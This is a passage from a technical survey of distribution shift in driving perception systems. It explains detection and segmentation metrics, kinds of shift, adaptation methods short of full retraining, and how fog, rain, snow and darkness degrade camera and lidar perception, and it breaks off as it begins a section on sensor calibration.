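# Distribution shift in deployed perception systems, and whether human feedback can replace retraining

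## Perception models, distribution shift and the meanings of "without retraining"

A perception model is a trained network that turns data from a vehicle's or robot's sensors into a description of the scene, including where other road users are, which surface is road and which space is free. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and off-road machines depend on such models. The usual sensors are cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. Developers train the models on recordings in which people or other programs have marked the right answers. Accuracy can be high on new recordings from similar places, weather and sensors, but it often falls when those conditions differ. Researchers call the difference between training data and deployment data a distribution shift.

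The standard remedy for distribution shift is to record the new conditions, label the recordings and train the model again. This is slow and expensive, which explains the interest in cheaper methods, especially those that use feedback from people who can see what the model got wrong. Researchers often describe such methods as working "without retraining", but they use the phrase both for methods that leave the network's weights unchanged and for methods that change all of them.

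### From a camera frame to the planner

When a cyclist rides twenty metres ahead of a car, the car's camera captures a frame that shows the scene's appearance in detail but doesn't measure distance directly. In the same instant, a lidar sweep produces a sparse cloud of points, each with a measured range. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a trade-press account of a talk by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes the first steps inside the car's own chip. The chip converts and denoises the raw image, stores copies at several resolutions and cuts out the regions that the network needs. Meanwhile, graphics processors turn the lidar returns into points and into maps of range and intensity.

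The next stage is easiest to follow in a small network. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) describes work at the Japanese company TIER IV on a lidar detector with about five million parameters. Its encoder (1,360 parameters) sorts the points into vertical columns 0.32 metres wide and condenses each column into a few numbers. The backbone (4.2 million) extracts spatial patterns from the resulting top-down grid, the neck (0.6 million) combines patterns of different sizes, and the head (0.25 million) converts them into boxes.

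A camera detector marks a cyclist with a rectangle measured in pixels, while a lidar detector uses a 3D box measured in metres. *CLIFE* (2026), which describes a roadside camera-and-lidar system, uses a notation in which each box has a class, a confidence score and an identity number that a tracker keeps stable from frame to frame. A segmentation model instead labels every pixel, for example as road or person. *CoopOcc* (2026) covers another form of output, which divides the space around the vehicle into small cubes and marks which are occupied, and by what.

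The planner, the part of the driving system that chooses path and speed, works from these outputs. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a tracker links boxes over time and refines the estimate of each object's motion. The lidar returns also fill a grid of free and occupied space, which the planner uses to check for collisions. In Waymo's design, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), an encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, semantic labels and embeddings, which are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning for a human reader. A decoder turns these into predictions and trajectories, and a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories. Embeddings limit human feedback because a person can't point to the mistake in one, as they could with a misplaced box.

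### The two standard scores

Object detectors receive a mean average precision, or mAP. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. Suppose the test data hold four cyclists and the detector offers five boxes which, in order of confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The detector reaches the first cyclist at a precision of 1, the second at 1 and the third at 3/4. It never finds the fourth, which counts as 0. Average precision is the mean of the four values, 0.69. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth this calculation.)

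Whether a detection counts as correct depends on a distance tolerance. The widely used nuScenes driving benchmark averages scores over four tolerances, which require the centre of the box to lie within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres of the true centre. If the third cyclist's box is 0.8 metres off, it misses the 0.5-metre tolerance, average precision at that tolerance drops to 0.50, and the cyclist score becomes 0.64. The mAP is the mean over classes, so with 0.70 for pedestrians and 0.80 for vehicles it is 0.71, or 71 on the 0-to-100 scale that many papers use.

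Segmentation models are scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the average of the scores for each class. A class's score is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the sum of those pixels, the false alarms and the misses. For example, an image has 100 pixels, of which 90 show road and 10 show a pedestrian. The model labels six pedestrian pixels correctly, calls the other four road, and calls two road pixels pedestrian. The pedestrian class scores 6 / (6 + 2 + 4) = 0.50 and the road class scores 88 / (88 + 4 + 2) = 0.94. The mIoU is therefore 0.72, although the model labels 94% of the pixels correctly.

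A detector can have a reasonable mean score across classes and still fail on one of them. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection* (Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues, 2026) took detectors trained on car data and tested them on lidar recordings from a bicycle in Munich. One detector scored 48.4 mAP, the mean of 68.5 for vehicles, 48.9 for cyclists and 27.9 for pedestrians.

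### What can shift

Let x be the sensor input and y the correct answer. The model is trained in a source domain with joint distribution p(x,y) and must work in a target domain with joint distribution q(x,y). A shift is any difference between these distributions. Since p(x,y) equals both p(x)p(y|x) and p(y)p(x|y), the difference can be in any of these factors. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, classifies shifts by which factor differs.

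In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input stays the same (q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x)). The usual example is fog, which reduces the contrast of an image of a cyclist but doesn't change the correct label. In the bicycle recordings, the shift comes from the low sensor position. The points on poles and bushes resemble standing people far more from there than from a car roof, and some of the detectors falsely reported many pedestrians.

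A label shift changes the class frequencies, q(y) ≠ p(y), while each class keeps its appearance. Cyclists make up less than 1% of the nuScenes annotations but 14% of the boxes in the Munich data (2,496 of about 18,200). A detector trained on few examples of a class tends to under-report it. The Munich data is not a pure label shift because the viewpoint also changed, and real deployments usually mix both kinds of change.

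Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, q(y|x) ≠ p(y|x). If one dataset's rules put a bicycle and its rider in one box and another's put them in two, the same image has a different right answer under each. The same kind of change occurs when an off-road operator counts tall grass as drivable but the training labels called it an obstacle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type because the change is external to the learning procedure. Unlabelled images can reveal that the inputs look different, but not what somebody now wants the labels to mean, so a person has to supply that information.

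*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where the target contains inputs that the source never did. For example, if no dense fog appeared in training, there is no source p(y|x) for a dense-fog image to use as a comparison. Some shifts also don't reduce accuracy appreciably. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, leaves out a test of object recognition in driving across locations because it produced no appreciable drop.

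### How an average hides a rare condition

Koh and colleagues treat data as a mixture of domains, each with its own share. Many deployments disappoint because overall accuracy can hide poor performance in a rare domain. If a model is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in fog, and fog makes up 2% of driving, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 60 = 94.3%. That is only 0.7 points below the clear-weather figure, although errors are eight times as frequent in fog.

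Now suppose an update raises accuracy in clear weather to 96% but cuts it in fog to 20%. Average accuracy rises to 94.5%, but in a month when fog fills a fifth of the driving hours, the updated model would score 80.8% and the old one 88%. Because an average can hide such a drop, Koh and colleagues judge many tasks by accuracy in the worst domain. One of their models, which classifies land use from satellite images, reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Anyone claiming that feedback has adapted a model likewise needs to report accuracy separately for the old and new conditions.

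### Degrees of change, from the input to the whole model

The table orders the options by how much of the model they alter.

| Change | Data from the new conditions | Computation | Delay before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the input | None, or a measurement of the sensor error | Small for a geometric fix, large for a generative model | None beyond processing each frame |
| Give a frozen model context | A prompt, a map entry or stored examples | Usually one pass through the network | Almost none |
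| Update normalization values | Unlabelled frames, enough for stable statistics | Forward passes only | Until enough frames arrive |
| Train an adapter | Roughly a hundred labelled examples or more | A training run with few trainable parameters | Training and validation |
| Fine-tune all weights on little data | Hundreds to a few thousand labelled frames | A training run over the whole network | Training and validation |
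| Full retraining | A large labelled set, usually with the old data | Up to tens of thousands of processor-hours | Collection, labelling, training and validation |

Correcting the input means placing a function ψ in front of an unchanged model f, so that y = f(ψ(x)). The function can be a simple rotation of a point cloud to undo a sensor's tilt, or a much more complex generative model that redraws a foggy image as a clear one. Xiao and Snoek note that the generative approach works on a single frame but is slower than other methods because it updates each frame repeatedly. A redrawn image may also contain details that the sensor never measured.

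Context also leaves the weights frozen, but adds an input such as a text prompt, a remembered observation or a note that a road is closed. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, stress that a robot can act differently with the same parameters by updating its memory or its estimate of the scene. However, context can draw only on distinctions that the frozen network already makes. Kethavath and Hu (2026), in *Low-Data Supervised Adaptation Outperforms Prompting for Cloud Segmentation Under Domain Shift*, tried sixty prompt variants for finding clouds in satellite images with a model that segments images from text descriptions. All sixty did worse than the plain class names, which reached an mIoU of 0.255. Training on about eight labelled images beat that score. Satellite images are very different from ordinary photographs, and a model would probably respond better to prompts on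 images closer to those it was trained on.

Many networks rescale their internal signals as (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), where the normalization values μ and σ² are the running mean and variance from training and ε is a small constant. When fog or darkness changes the signals' mean and variance, the system can compute new values from current frames, or blend old and new, without labels. This requires many frames from one condition, which a car at the edge of a fog bank does not have, and it does not help networks without batch normalization, such as Vision Transformers. Other run-time methods go further and adjust weights to make the model's predictions more confident (entropy minimization).

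An adapter adds a small set of trainable parameters to frozen weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. Adapting a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix at rank 16 means training 32,000 numbers instead of a million. *MotoVerse* (2026), a benchmark on motorcycles in dense traffic, adapted a model of 2.13 billion parameters by training 0.30% of them. The adapter in *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (2026) has fewer than a million parameters.

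The accuracy lost by training only adapters seems to depend on the task. Kethavath and Hu found adapters 0.03 to 0.09 mIoU behind fine-tuning of all weights. In *Open Vision Banana* (2026), the best adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 5 points on the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset, but did better on depth and surface orientation after a similar number of training samples. *ER-LoRA* (Yan, Zhang and Tan, 2025) also beat full fine-tuning on depth estimation in rain, fog, snow and darkness, using training images from clear conditions only. Labelling every pixel appears to benefit from changing all the weights, while estimating depth and surface orientation doesn't appear to require it.

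The TIER IV experiment gives the clearest driving figures for fine-tuning on little data. A detector trained on robotaxi data scored 53.1 mAP on a bus with a different lidar layout. Fine-tuning on 10% of the labelled bus data, at most about 1,300 frames, raised the score to 61.8, and using all of the bus data raised it to 64.6. Training on both vehicles' data together gave 64.5. A tenth of the labels gave about three-quarters of the gain, but the conditions were favourable, because the region and annotation rules were the same and only the sensors differed. When Tanaka and colleagues replaced the human labels with pseudo-labels, which are a larger model's predictions treated as truth, the score fell to 52.0.

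In the bicycle study, by contrast, Finkbeiner and colleagues gained 13.7 to 23.4 points by fine-tuning on 941 machine-labelled frames. Their labels came from an ensemble of detectors with different training sets, and a tracker checked the labels for consistency over time. These two steps may explain much of the difference between the results. In the bus experiment, performance fell mainly on bicycles and pedestrians, the objects the labelling model handled worst.

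Changing every weight on a small dataset can also cause forgetting, the loss of accuracy in the old conditions. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that tuning one block of layers could work better than tuning all of them, and that the best block depended on the shift. Tuning the first block worked best for corrupted images, where it beat full fine-tuning by almost 3% on average in one test, while tuning the last layer worked best for changed labels. The bus detector loosely fits this pattern. Tuning only the backbone and neck of the jointly trained model gave 65.6, compared with 65.1 for tuning the whole network.

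Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page gives a figure of 70,000 GPU-hours for full retraining of 48 networks, which is about eight years on one GPU or three days on a thousand. The figure is old, since InsideEVs' *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Discusses Autopilot, Full Self-Driving, PyTorch* reports it from a talk Karpathy gave while at Tesla. It also excludes labelling.

A smaller update still needs testing. Gao and colleagues point out that new weights need validation before release, and a 0.3% adapter consists of new weights. Waymo tests each improvement in simulation and deploys it only after its safety framework confirms "the absence of unreasonable risk". Adjusting inputs or normalization values while the vehicle is on the road is fast because it bypasses a release, but the vehicle then drives with a configuration that nobody has tested in exactly that form.

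### What people can tell a model

A full label gives the class and position of every object in a frame, and so also shows that nothing else is there. All other feedback carries less information. A correction fixes one error, as when a person clicks on a cyclist the model missed. It doesn't show whether the rest of the frame is right, because the person may have left a box untouched without noticing it. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls corrections instructive because the person has to produce the better answer. Ratings and comparisons are evaluative because they judge what the model has already produced.

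Binary feedback, a yes or no to one prediction, takes the least effort to give of the evaluative forms. A yes confirms the label, but a no to "pedestrian" in a system with ten classes leaves nine other classes, and the possibility that nothing is there. A bigger problem is that people can only judge boxes the system has drawn, so they can't flag a cyclist it overlooked. Yes-or-no answers therefore give direct information about precision but almost none about recall, even though, as Finkbeiner and colleagues observe, a miss is more dangerous than a false alarm for cyclists and pedestrians.

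Drivers give feedback through demonstrations and takeovers. A demonstration shows a good path, regardless of what the model proposed. It is mainly useful for the planner and gives only indirect evidence about perception, as when a driver steers around something the model did not report. A takeover shows when the driver expected trouble, but not which component was at fault or what the correct output was. Sometimes nothing was wrong and the driver was just being cautious.

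A preference is a judgement that one of two outputs is better. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, follow common practice in modelling it with the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores that a learned reward function gives to outputs A and B, then the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(β r(A)) / [exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B))]

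where β expresses how consistently people choose the higher-scoring output. With β = 1 and scores of 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts r until such probabilities match the recorded choices, and direct preference optimization (DPO) builds on the same formula without a separate reward model. Corrections fit in as well: Metz and colleagues treat a corrected output as preferred to the original, so every repaired box can also supply a preference pair.

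The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, so a preference does not indicate whether either output is good enough. If both descriptions of the road omit the cyclist, a person can still choose the tidier one, and the training signal will contain no information about the omission.

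## Fog, rain, snow, darkness and glare

A detector can miss a cyclist in fog for two reasons. The sensor may receive too little light from the cyclist, or it may receive enough but produce an image unlike anything in the training data. Retraining, adapters and human feedback can all help a model with unfamiliar images, but none of them can restore a signal the sensor never recorded. How much they can help with a given sensor and kind of weather therefore depends on how much of the lost accuracy is due to the model rather than the signal.

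### Fog in a camera image

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere towards it. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, applied the standard optical model of this process to driving scenes:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is the brightness the camera records. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera from distance d, and the attenuation coefficient β is larger in thicker fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is 2.996/β. In fog with a visibility of 150 m, β is therefore about 0.02 per metre.

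At 50 m, t is exp(−1), or 0.37. Suppose a cyclist's dark jacket has a brightness of 0.2, the wall just behind it 0.5 and the fog 0.8. In the foggy image, the jacket has a brightness of 0.58 and the wall 0.69. The fog adds the same amount to both, so the difference between them shrinks only by the factor t, from 0.30 to 0.11. At 100 m, 14% of the contrast would remain.

Detectors depend on such differences because they mark the edges of objects. As the edges fade, the detector's confidence in a box falls, and a deployed detector drops every box below a fixed threshold. If the cyclist's score falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the detector no longer passes the cyclist to the planner. The mAP may hardly change, because it is calculated from boxes ranked by confidence, without this threshold. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate threshold for each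 kind of weather can recover these objects with a stated increase in false alarms. This would leave the weights unchanged, but setting the thresholds would still require labelled examples from each kind of weather.

### Fog in a lidar sweep

A lidar pulse passes through the fog twice, on the way to the object and back, which multiplies its power by exp(−2βd), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the object. If the fog weakens the laser as much as it weakens visible light, then in 150 m visibility a pulse returning from an object at 50 m has exp(−2), or about 14%, of its clear-air power. The return also weakens with distance in clear air, so moving an object from 25 m to 50 m cuts it to a quarter without fog and to 9% in this fog.

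Fog also produces its own echoes. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) models the received power as the sum of a weakened echo from the solid object and a spread-out echo from the droplets, which is strongest close to the sensor. A lidar usually reports the highest peak as a point. When the fog's peak is higher than the object's, the point appears a few metres in front of the car instead of on the object, which can contribute to both a missed object and a false obstacle.

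This model also explains a pattern in real recordings. In one foggy scene with a hill on the left of the road and open land on the right, almost all the false points lay on the right. The hill returned a stronger echo than the fog did, while the pulses sent over open land hit only droplets.

In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured how often an object still produces the strongest echo in fog. They parked cars 10 to 20 m from a lidar, released fog from a machine between them, and stored the full received signal instead of only its peaks. In the hardest sequences, the cars' echoes averaged less than 40% of their clear-air strength. The car produced the strongest peak for just 11.6% of the rays aimed at it, and one of the three strongest for 34.9%. Typical lidars output only the two or three strongest peaks, so about two-thirds of the car's surface would be missing from the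 point cloud. Changing a detector that works on point clouds cannot recover those returns, but a detector that reads the full signal might find some of them.

Fog has little effect on automotive radar. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) notes that radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, while fog droplets measure 1 to 40 micrometres, too small to affect such long waves noticeably. Lidar uses wavelengths of 0.9 to 1.6 micrometres, close to the size of the smaller droplets, which scatter its light strongly. But radar gives only coarse geometry, as *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes, so it can detect an object ahead without showing whether it is a cyclist or a signpost.

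### Rain, spray and dirt on the lens

Raindrops are much larger and sparser than fog droplets, so they act more like many small objects than a continuous haze. A drop near a lidar returns an isolated point, which most detectors can ignore. Spray from a lorry's tyres is harder to ignore because it forms a dense cloud that moves at the lorry's speed. A detector may report the cloud as another vehicle, or stretch the lorry's bounding box backwards to include it. The film of water on a wet road reflects laser pulses away from the sensor, so parts of the road surface are missing from the point cloud. The film also mirrors headlights and vehicles, which can produce duplicate detections in camera images.

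Rain affects radar more than fog does because a raindrop's diameter is close to the radar's wavelength, but the effect is still modest at driving distances. *4DRaL* (2026) compares lidar and radar at recognizing a place from an earlier recording. With lidar, the first match was correct 94.4% of the time at night, 93.7% in moderate rain and 87.7% in heavy rain. With radar, it was correct 88.4%, 90.1% and 88.1% of the time, so radar was more accurate only in heavy rain, by 0.4 percentage points.

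Water or dirt on the lens degrades a camera's image more than drops in the air do. It covers the same part of the view in frame after frame, so a tracker can't fill the gap from the previous frame. A drop on the lens also bends light, which can displace or distort an object in the image. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) report in *RAF* that of the 58 sequences in K-Radar, a dataset of camera, lidar and radar recordings in several kinds of weather, 28 had a partly covered camera image and nine had an image in which no object was visible.

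### Snow

Falling snow produces false lidar points and blocks some of the pulses. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, studied recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where snowflakes made up 9% of the lidar points on average and 28% in the worst frame. Filtering out the flakes raised average precision for cars by 6.7% on average. On a Canadian dataset with less snow and a coarser lidar, the filter made almost no difference. However, the detectors tested on the Canadian dataset had already been fine-tuned on half of it, while those tested on the Michigan recordings had been trained only on clear-weather data.

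Snow on the ground causes a different kind of error. The camera may work perfectly, but snow hides the lane markings, and a model trained on bare roads may put the lane boundary along a tyre track or the edge of a snowbank. Better sensors wouldn't help much. The vehicle needs a map or a rule about where to drive when the markings are hidden. Drivers on snowy roads often follow the tracks of the cars ahead, even where these depart from the painted lanes. A person can therefore give the model information that no sensor measures, which is rarely possible with fog.

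### Darkness and glare

Light reaches a camera as individual photons, and their number varies at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N. With 10,000 photons the noise is 1% of the signal, but with 100 photons it is 10%. At 100 photons, a pedestrian's coat that is 10% brighter than the road differs from it by no more than the noise in a single pixel. The detector can average over many pixels, but this loses fine detail, and small or distant people disappear first.

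In low light, the camera can amplify the signal, which also amplifies the noise, or keep the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves. The blur in pixels is f·v·T/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, v the sideways speed, T the exposure time and d the distance. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a cyclist crossing 20 m ahead at 5 m/s, a 2-millisecond exposure gives half a pixel of blur and a 20-millisecond exposure gives five pixels. The cyclist's body is only about 25 pixels wide at that distance, so five pixels of blur removes much of the outline and can shift the edge of the bounding box.

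Night also changes what is visible. A car appears as a pair of lights rather than a body with windows and wheels, and headlamps illuminate a pedestrian's legs more than the head. Even a noiseless camera would therefore record images that differ from daytime training data. Lidar and radar supply their own illumination, so darkness barely affects them.

In glare the camera receives too much light. A 12-bit pixel has a maximum value of 4,095, and anything brighter is recorded as that value. If the low sun and the traffic light beside it both exceed the limit, no later processing can recover the difference between them. Automatic exposure then darkens the rest of the image, which can hide a pedestrian in the shade. Light that scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen adds a pale haze, much like the term A(1 − t) in the fog equation. Many automotive cameras combine several exposures to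 reduce saturation, but this causes some ghosting around moving objects. The US road safety regulator's investigation of Tesla crashes in poor visibility includes glare among its conditions.

### How much accuracy is lost

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on clear daytime frames from the BDD100K driving dataset. They tested the detectors without adaptation on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in bad weather and at night. The detectors lost 0 to 3% of their clear-weather score in fog, 19 to 35% in rain, 16 to 24% in snow and 50 to 63% at night.

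The clearest figures for lidar in real fog are still the older ones from Hahner and colleagues, who used the Seeing Through Fog dataset because it has separate test sets for light and dense fog. Panwar and colleagues ran a camera test in simulated fog of known density. The table shows both sets of results, along with K-Radar scores for a detector that combines lidar and radar. The scoring rules differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

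| Source | Sensor and model | Data | Clear | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahin and colleagues | Camera, YOLO11m | BDD100K to ACDC, real | 68.2 | Fog 68.8, rain 51.7, snow 51.6, night 31.7 |
| Mahin and colleagues | Camera, Faster R-CNN | BDD100K to ACDC, real | 55.9 | Fog 60.0, rain 45.2, snow 47.0, night 27.8 |
| Panwar and colleagues | Camera, YOLOv8-m | FogDrive, simulated | 69.2 | Visibility 165 m 56.1, 100 m 45.9, 50 m 27.2 |
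| Hahner and colleagues | Lidar, PV-RCNN, cars only | Seeing Through Fog, real | 77.1 | Light fog 70.2, dense fog 46.0 |
| Hahner and colleagues | Lidar, PointPillars, cars only | Seeing Through Fog, real | 74.6 | Light fog 68.5, dense fog 35.2 |
| Park and colleagues | Lidar and radar, L4DR, cars only | K-Radar, real | 76.8 | Fog 89.7, rain 78.2, sleet 59.3, heavy snow 53.8 |

The night figures for cameras probably overstate how much detection worsens in the dark. The mAP gives all four classes equal weight, but the night images contain 2,000 cars, 829 people, 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m's truck score fell from 63.4 to 5.7 and its bus score from 62.3 to 13.9, so most of the drop in mAP comes from just 79 vehicles. For cars and people alone, the average fell from 73.5 to 53.5, a loss of 27%, compared with 54% for all four classes. Darkness is still the hardest condition in this test,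 but by a smaller margin than under the four-class mAP.

In darkness and fog, the detectors missed many more objects, but their precision fell much less. For pedestrians at night, YOLO11m's recall fell from 55% to 36%, while its precision hardly moved, from 75% to 74%. In the simulated fog with 50 m visibility, YOLOv8-m's recall fell from 62% to 25% and its precision from 81% to 69%. If people were asked only whether each pedestrian box was correct, their answers would therefore look much the same at night as by day, even though YOLO11m misses almost two in three pedestrians at night.

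The model's confidence doesn't reveal the problem either. Mahin and colleagues measured the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that were right. For the three YOLO detectors, the gap stayed below 0.03 in all conditions and was slightly smaller at night than in clear daylight. The older DETR detector was overconfident in all conditions, with a gap of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. The measure counts only the boxes that a detector outputs, so it leaves out missed pedestrians. A system that refers frames to people only when its confidence is low would therefore overlook many of the frames where human help is most needed.

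### Why simulated and real weather give different answers

Simulated fog lowered YOLOv8-m's score by between 19% and 61%, while ACDC's real fog barely affected the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested. Part of the explanation is density, since much of ACDC's fog may be thin, though nobody measured the visibility in it. Labels may also contribute. Simulated images keep every box from the clear scene, including boxes around cars that the fog has hidden. Annotators working from real recordings may not draw a box around a car they can't see, and a detector then loses no points for missing it.

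Another weakness of real test sets is that the weather is never the only thing that changes. On K-Radar, L4DR scored 13 points higher in fog than in normal weather. Fog can't have made cars easier to detect, so the foggy sequences must have contained easier scenes. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, point out that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are out in fog, so each frame contains fewer objects. In the ACDC test, the clear images came from another dataset, so the roads and cameras changed along with the weather.

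Yang and Bos found that five lidar detectors became more accurate as snowfall got heavier, on both the Michigan and the Canadian data. The trend remained after the flakes were filtered out. Cars in heavy snow returned more lidar points, and the number of points on a car predicted detection far better than the amount of snow in the air did. Yang and Bos suspect that snow on the bodywork enlarges the car and gives it a matt surface, which reflects more laser light back to the sensor than shiny paint does. They haven't tested this, and differences between the recording sites could also contribute. Either way, the usual simulations of snow can't reproduce the result because they add flakes to the air and leave the cars bare.

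Corruption suites such as nuScenes-C, RoboBEV and Robo3D, all from 2023, apply artificial weather, darkness, blur or sensor faults to ordinary recordings, so the degraded frame shows exactly the same objects as the clean one. The formula used limits how realistic the result is. Darkening a daytime image doesn't add headlights or lit windows, and it leaves the sun's shadows in place. The fog equation uses a single brightness A for the whole image, which, as Sakaridis and colleagues acknowledge, is generally valid only by day. *SynFog* (2024) describes a more elaborate simulation that also renders fog under street lamps and vehicle lights.

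Most simulations also set fog density from visibility alone, although fogs with the same visibility can have droplets of different sizes and so return different amounts of laser light. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) reports that this simplification overstates lidar detection performance, mainly in dense fog. The error was small in moderate fog.

Human judgement of realism is a poor guide to which simulated images will best train a detector. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of foggy images, one from their own simulator and one from an older method. The participants judged the new simulator's image more realistic 93% of the time. The researchers then pre-trained a detector on each kind of simulated fog, and fine-tuned and tested it on real fog. Pre-training on the older method's images gave an mAP of 0.279, compared with 0.272 for the new simulator's,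 a difference well within the variation between training runs. People judge the colour and overall look of a scene, but a detector needs the cues that separate objects from their background. The same mismatch could affect any method that relies on people choosing which of two outputs looks better.

### How much of the loss is recoverable

In FogDrive, Panwar and colleagues trained detectors on clear and foggy versions of the same scenes, which helps separate the loss caused by degraded images from the loss caused by a lack of training on fog. At 50 m visibility, the clear-weather detector's score fell from 69.2 to 27.2, while a detector trained on that fog reached 64.7. The foggy images therefore still contained most of the necessary information, and about nine-tenths of the loss occurred because the clear-weather detector had not been trained on them.

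Real cameras would probably lose more. At 50 m in this fog, t is 0.05, so a difference of 76 grey levels in an 8-bit image shrinks to about four. A network can use four levels in a noiseless simulation, but camera noise may hide them on a real road. The simulated task also looks suspiciously easy, because the fog-trained detector scored 71.6 in moderate fog, more than the clear-weather detector scored in clear weather. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to fog smoothing away the distracting background.

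Removing the fog from the image before detection recovered only 40 to 50% of the loss. The best method overall was a 2009 formula that boosts contrast and needs no training. A modern network fine-tuned on FogDrive restored the images far more faithfully but helped the detector no more than the formula did. Correcting the input is therefore only a partial fix, at least in fog. The detector improves only if restoration brings back the cues it uses, and an image can look right to a person without them.

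For lidar, the balance seems to be the reverse. When Hahner and colleagues added simulated fog to the training data, PV-RCNN's score in real dense fog rose from 46.0 to 47.4, recovering 1.4 of the 31 points it had lost. PointPillars, the weakest of their five detectors, recovered about four of the 39 points it had lost. Ikeda and colleagues measured that most of a car's returns never reached the point cloud, which suggests that the detectors had little left to learn from, though the simulation may instead have been too unlike real fog. Missing returns would also limit what a lidar detector could learn from an operator's corrections in dense fog.

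Training on simulated data can even make a detector worse. Mohamed and Huang pre-trained detectors on up to 270,000 artificially fogged images, then fine-tuned them on the small number of real foggy images available. At the usual learning rate, these detectors performed worse than those trained on the real images alone. At a learning rate ten times higher, they performed better, but by at most 0.012 mAP.

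### What other sensors and pretrained models add

Another sensor can supply a signal that the first one has lost. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) reports tests of systems that share data between several vehicles in simulated weather. In fog that was absent from the training data, a model that combined lidar and camera scored 33.0, and one that combined radar and camera scored 65.1. In FogDrive, adding radar to a camera and lidar raised the score by only about one point at every fog density. The gain was smaller partly because FogDrive's radar faces forward and covers fewer than half of the labelled vehicles. But Panwar and colleagues had also trained both versions on fog, so the version without radar had already adapted. Radar seems to help most when the rest of the system has not adapted to the conditions.

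Adding a sensor can make a detector less accurate. Park and colleagues added a camera to a detector that uses lidar and radar, then retrained the whole system. On sequences where snow or rain completely covered the camera lens, the score fell from 38.8 without the camera to 25.4 with it. Where the lens was partly covered, the score fell from 73.0 to 68.8. The network had learned to use image features and kept using them when the covered lens made them useless.

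Their remedy relies on very coarse labels. They sorted the recordings into clean, partly covered and fully covered, and trained a small network on the two extremes to estimate how reliable each pixel is. The lidar and radar part of the detector stayed frozen. With unreliable pixels given less weight, the score recovered almost to the no-camera level on fully covered sequences, at 38.4, and exceeded that level on partly covered ones, at 74.5. Sorting whole recordings into three categories takes far less work than drawing boxes around every object. The new camera branch still needed ordinary training with labelled boxes, however, so the coarse labels only supplemented full labels.

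Large pretrained vision models address the other part of the loss, which comes from unfamiliar images. Their training photographs come from many places and include dark, wet and hazy scenes, so a foggy street differs less from their training data than from that of a network trained only on clear daytime driving. The low-rank adapter of Yan, Zhang and Tan builds on such a model, which helps to explain why it needed only clear training images. But pretraining does not guarantee robustness to fog. The YOLOv8-m detector that lost 61% of its score in FogDrive's densest fog had started from weights pretrained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs. Pretraining also cannot restore what the camera did not record because a pixel was saturated or snow covered the lens, so a model's output for those areas is only a guess.

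## Miscalibrated, moved and replaced sensors

A car's perception system can locate a cyclist incorrectly even in clear weather, with a sharp image and a full lidar sweep. It converts pixels and laser returns into positions on the road using stored measurements of each sensor, such as its height and the direction it faces. If a sensor moves, those measurements become wrong, and so do the positions. Replacing the sensors causes a different problem, because even if the new measurements are exact, the network has learned only from images and point clouds that the old sensors recorded.

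### How a point becomes a pixel

Intrinsic calibration gives a camera's focal length f in pixels, the principal point (u₀, v₀) where the optical axis meets the image, and a model of the lens's distortion. Extrinsic calibration gives a sensor's position and orientation relative to the vehicle or to another sensor, usually as a rotation R and a translation t. Time synchronization puts all sensors on one clock, so that the software combines a camera frame with lidar points from the same moment.

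To find where a lidar point p appears in the image, the software first converts it into the camera's coordinates:

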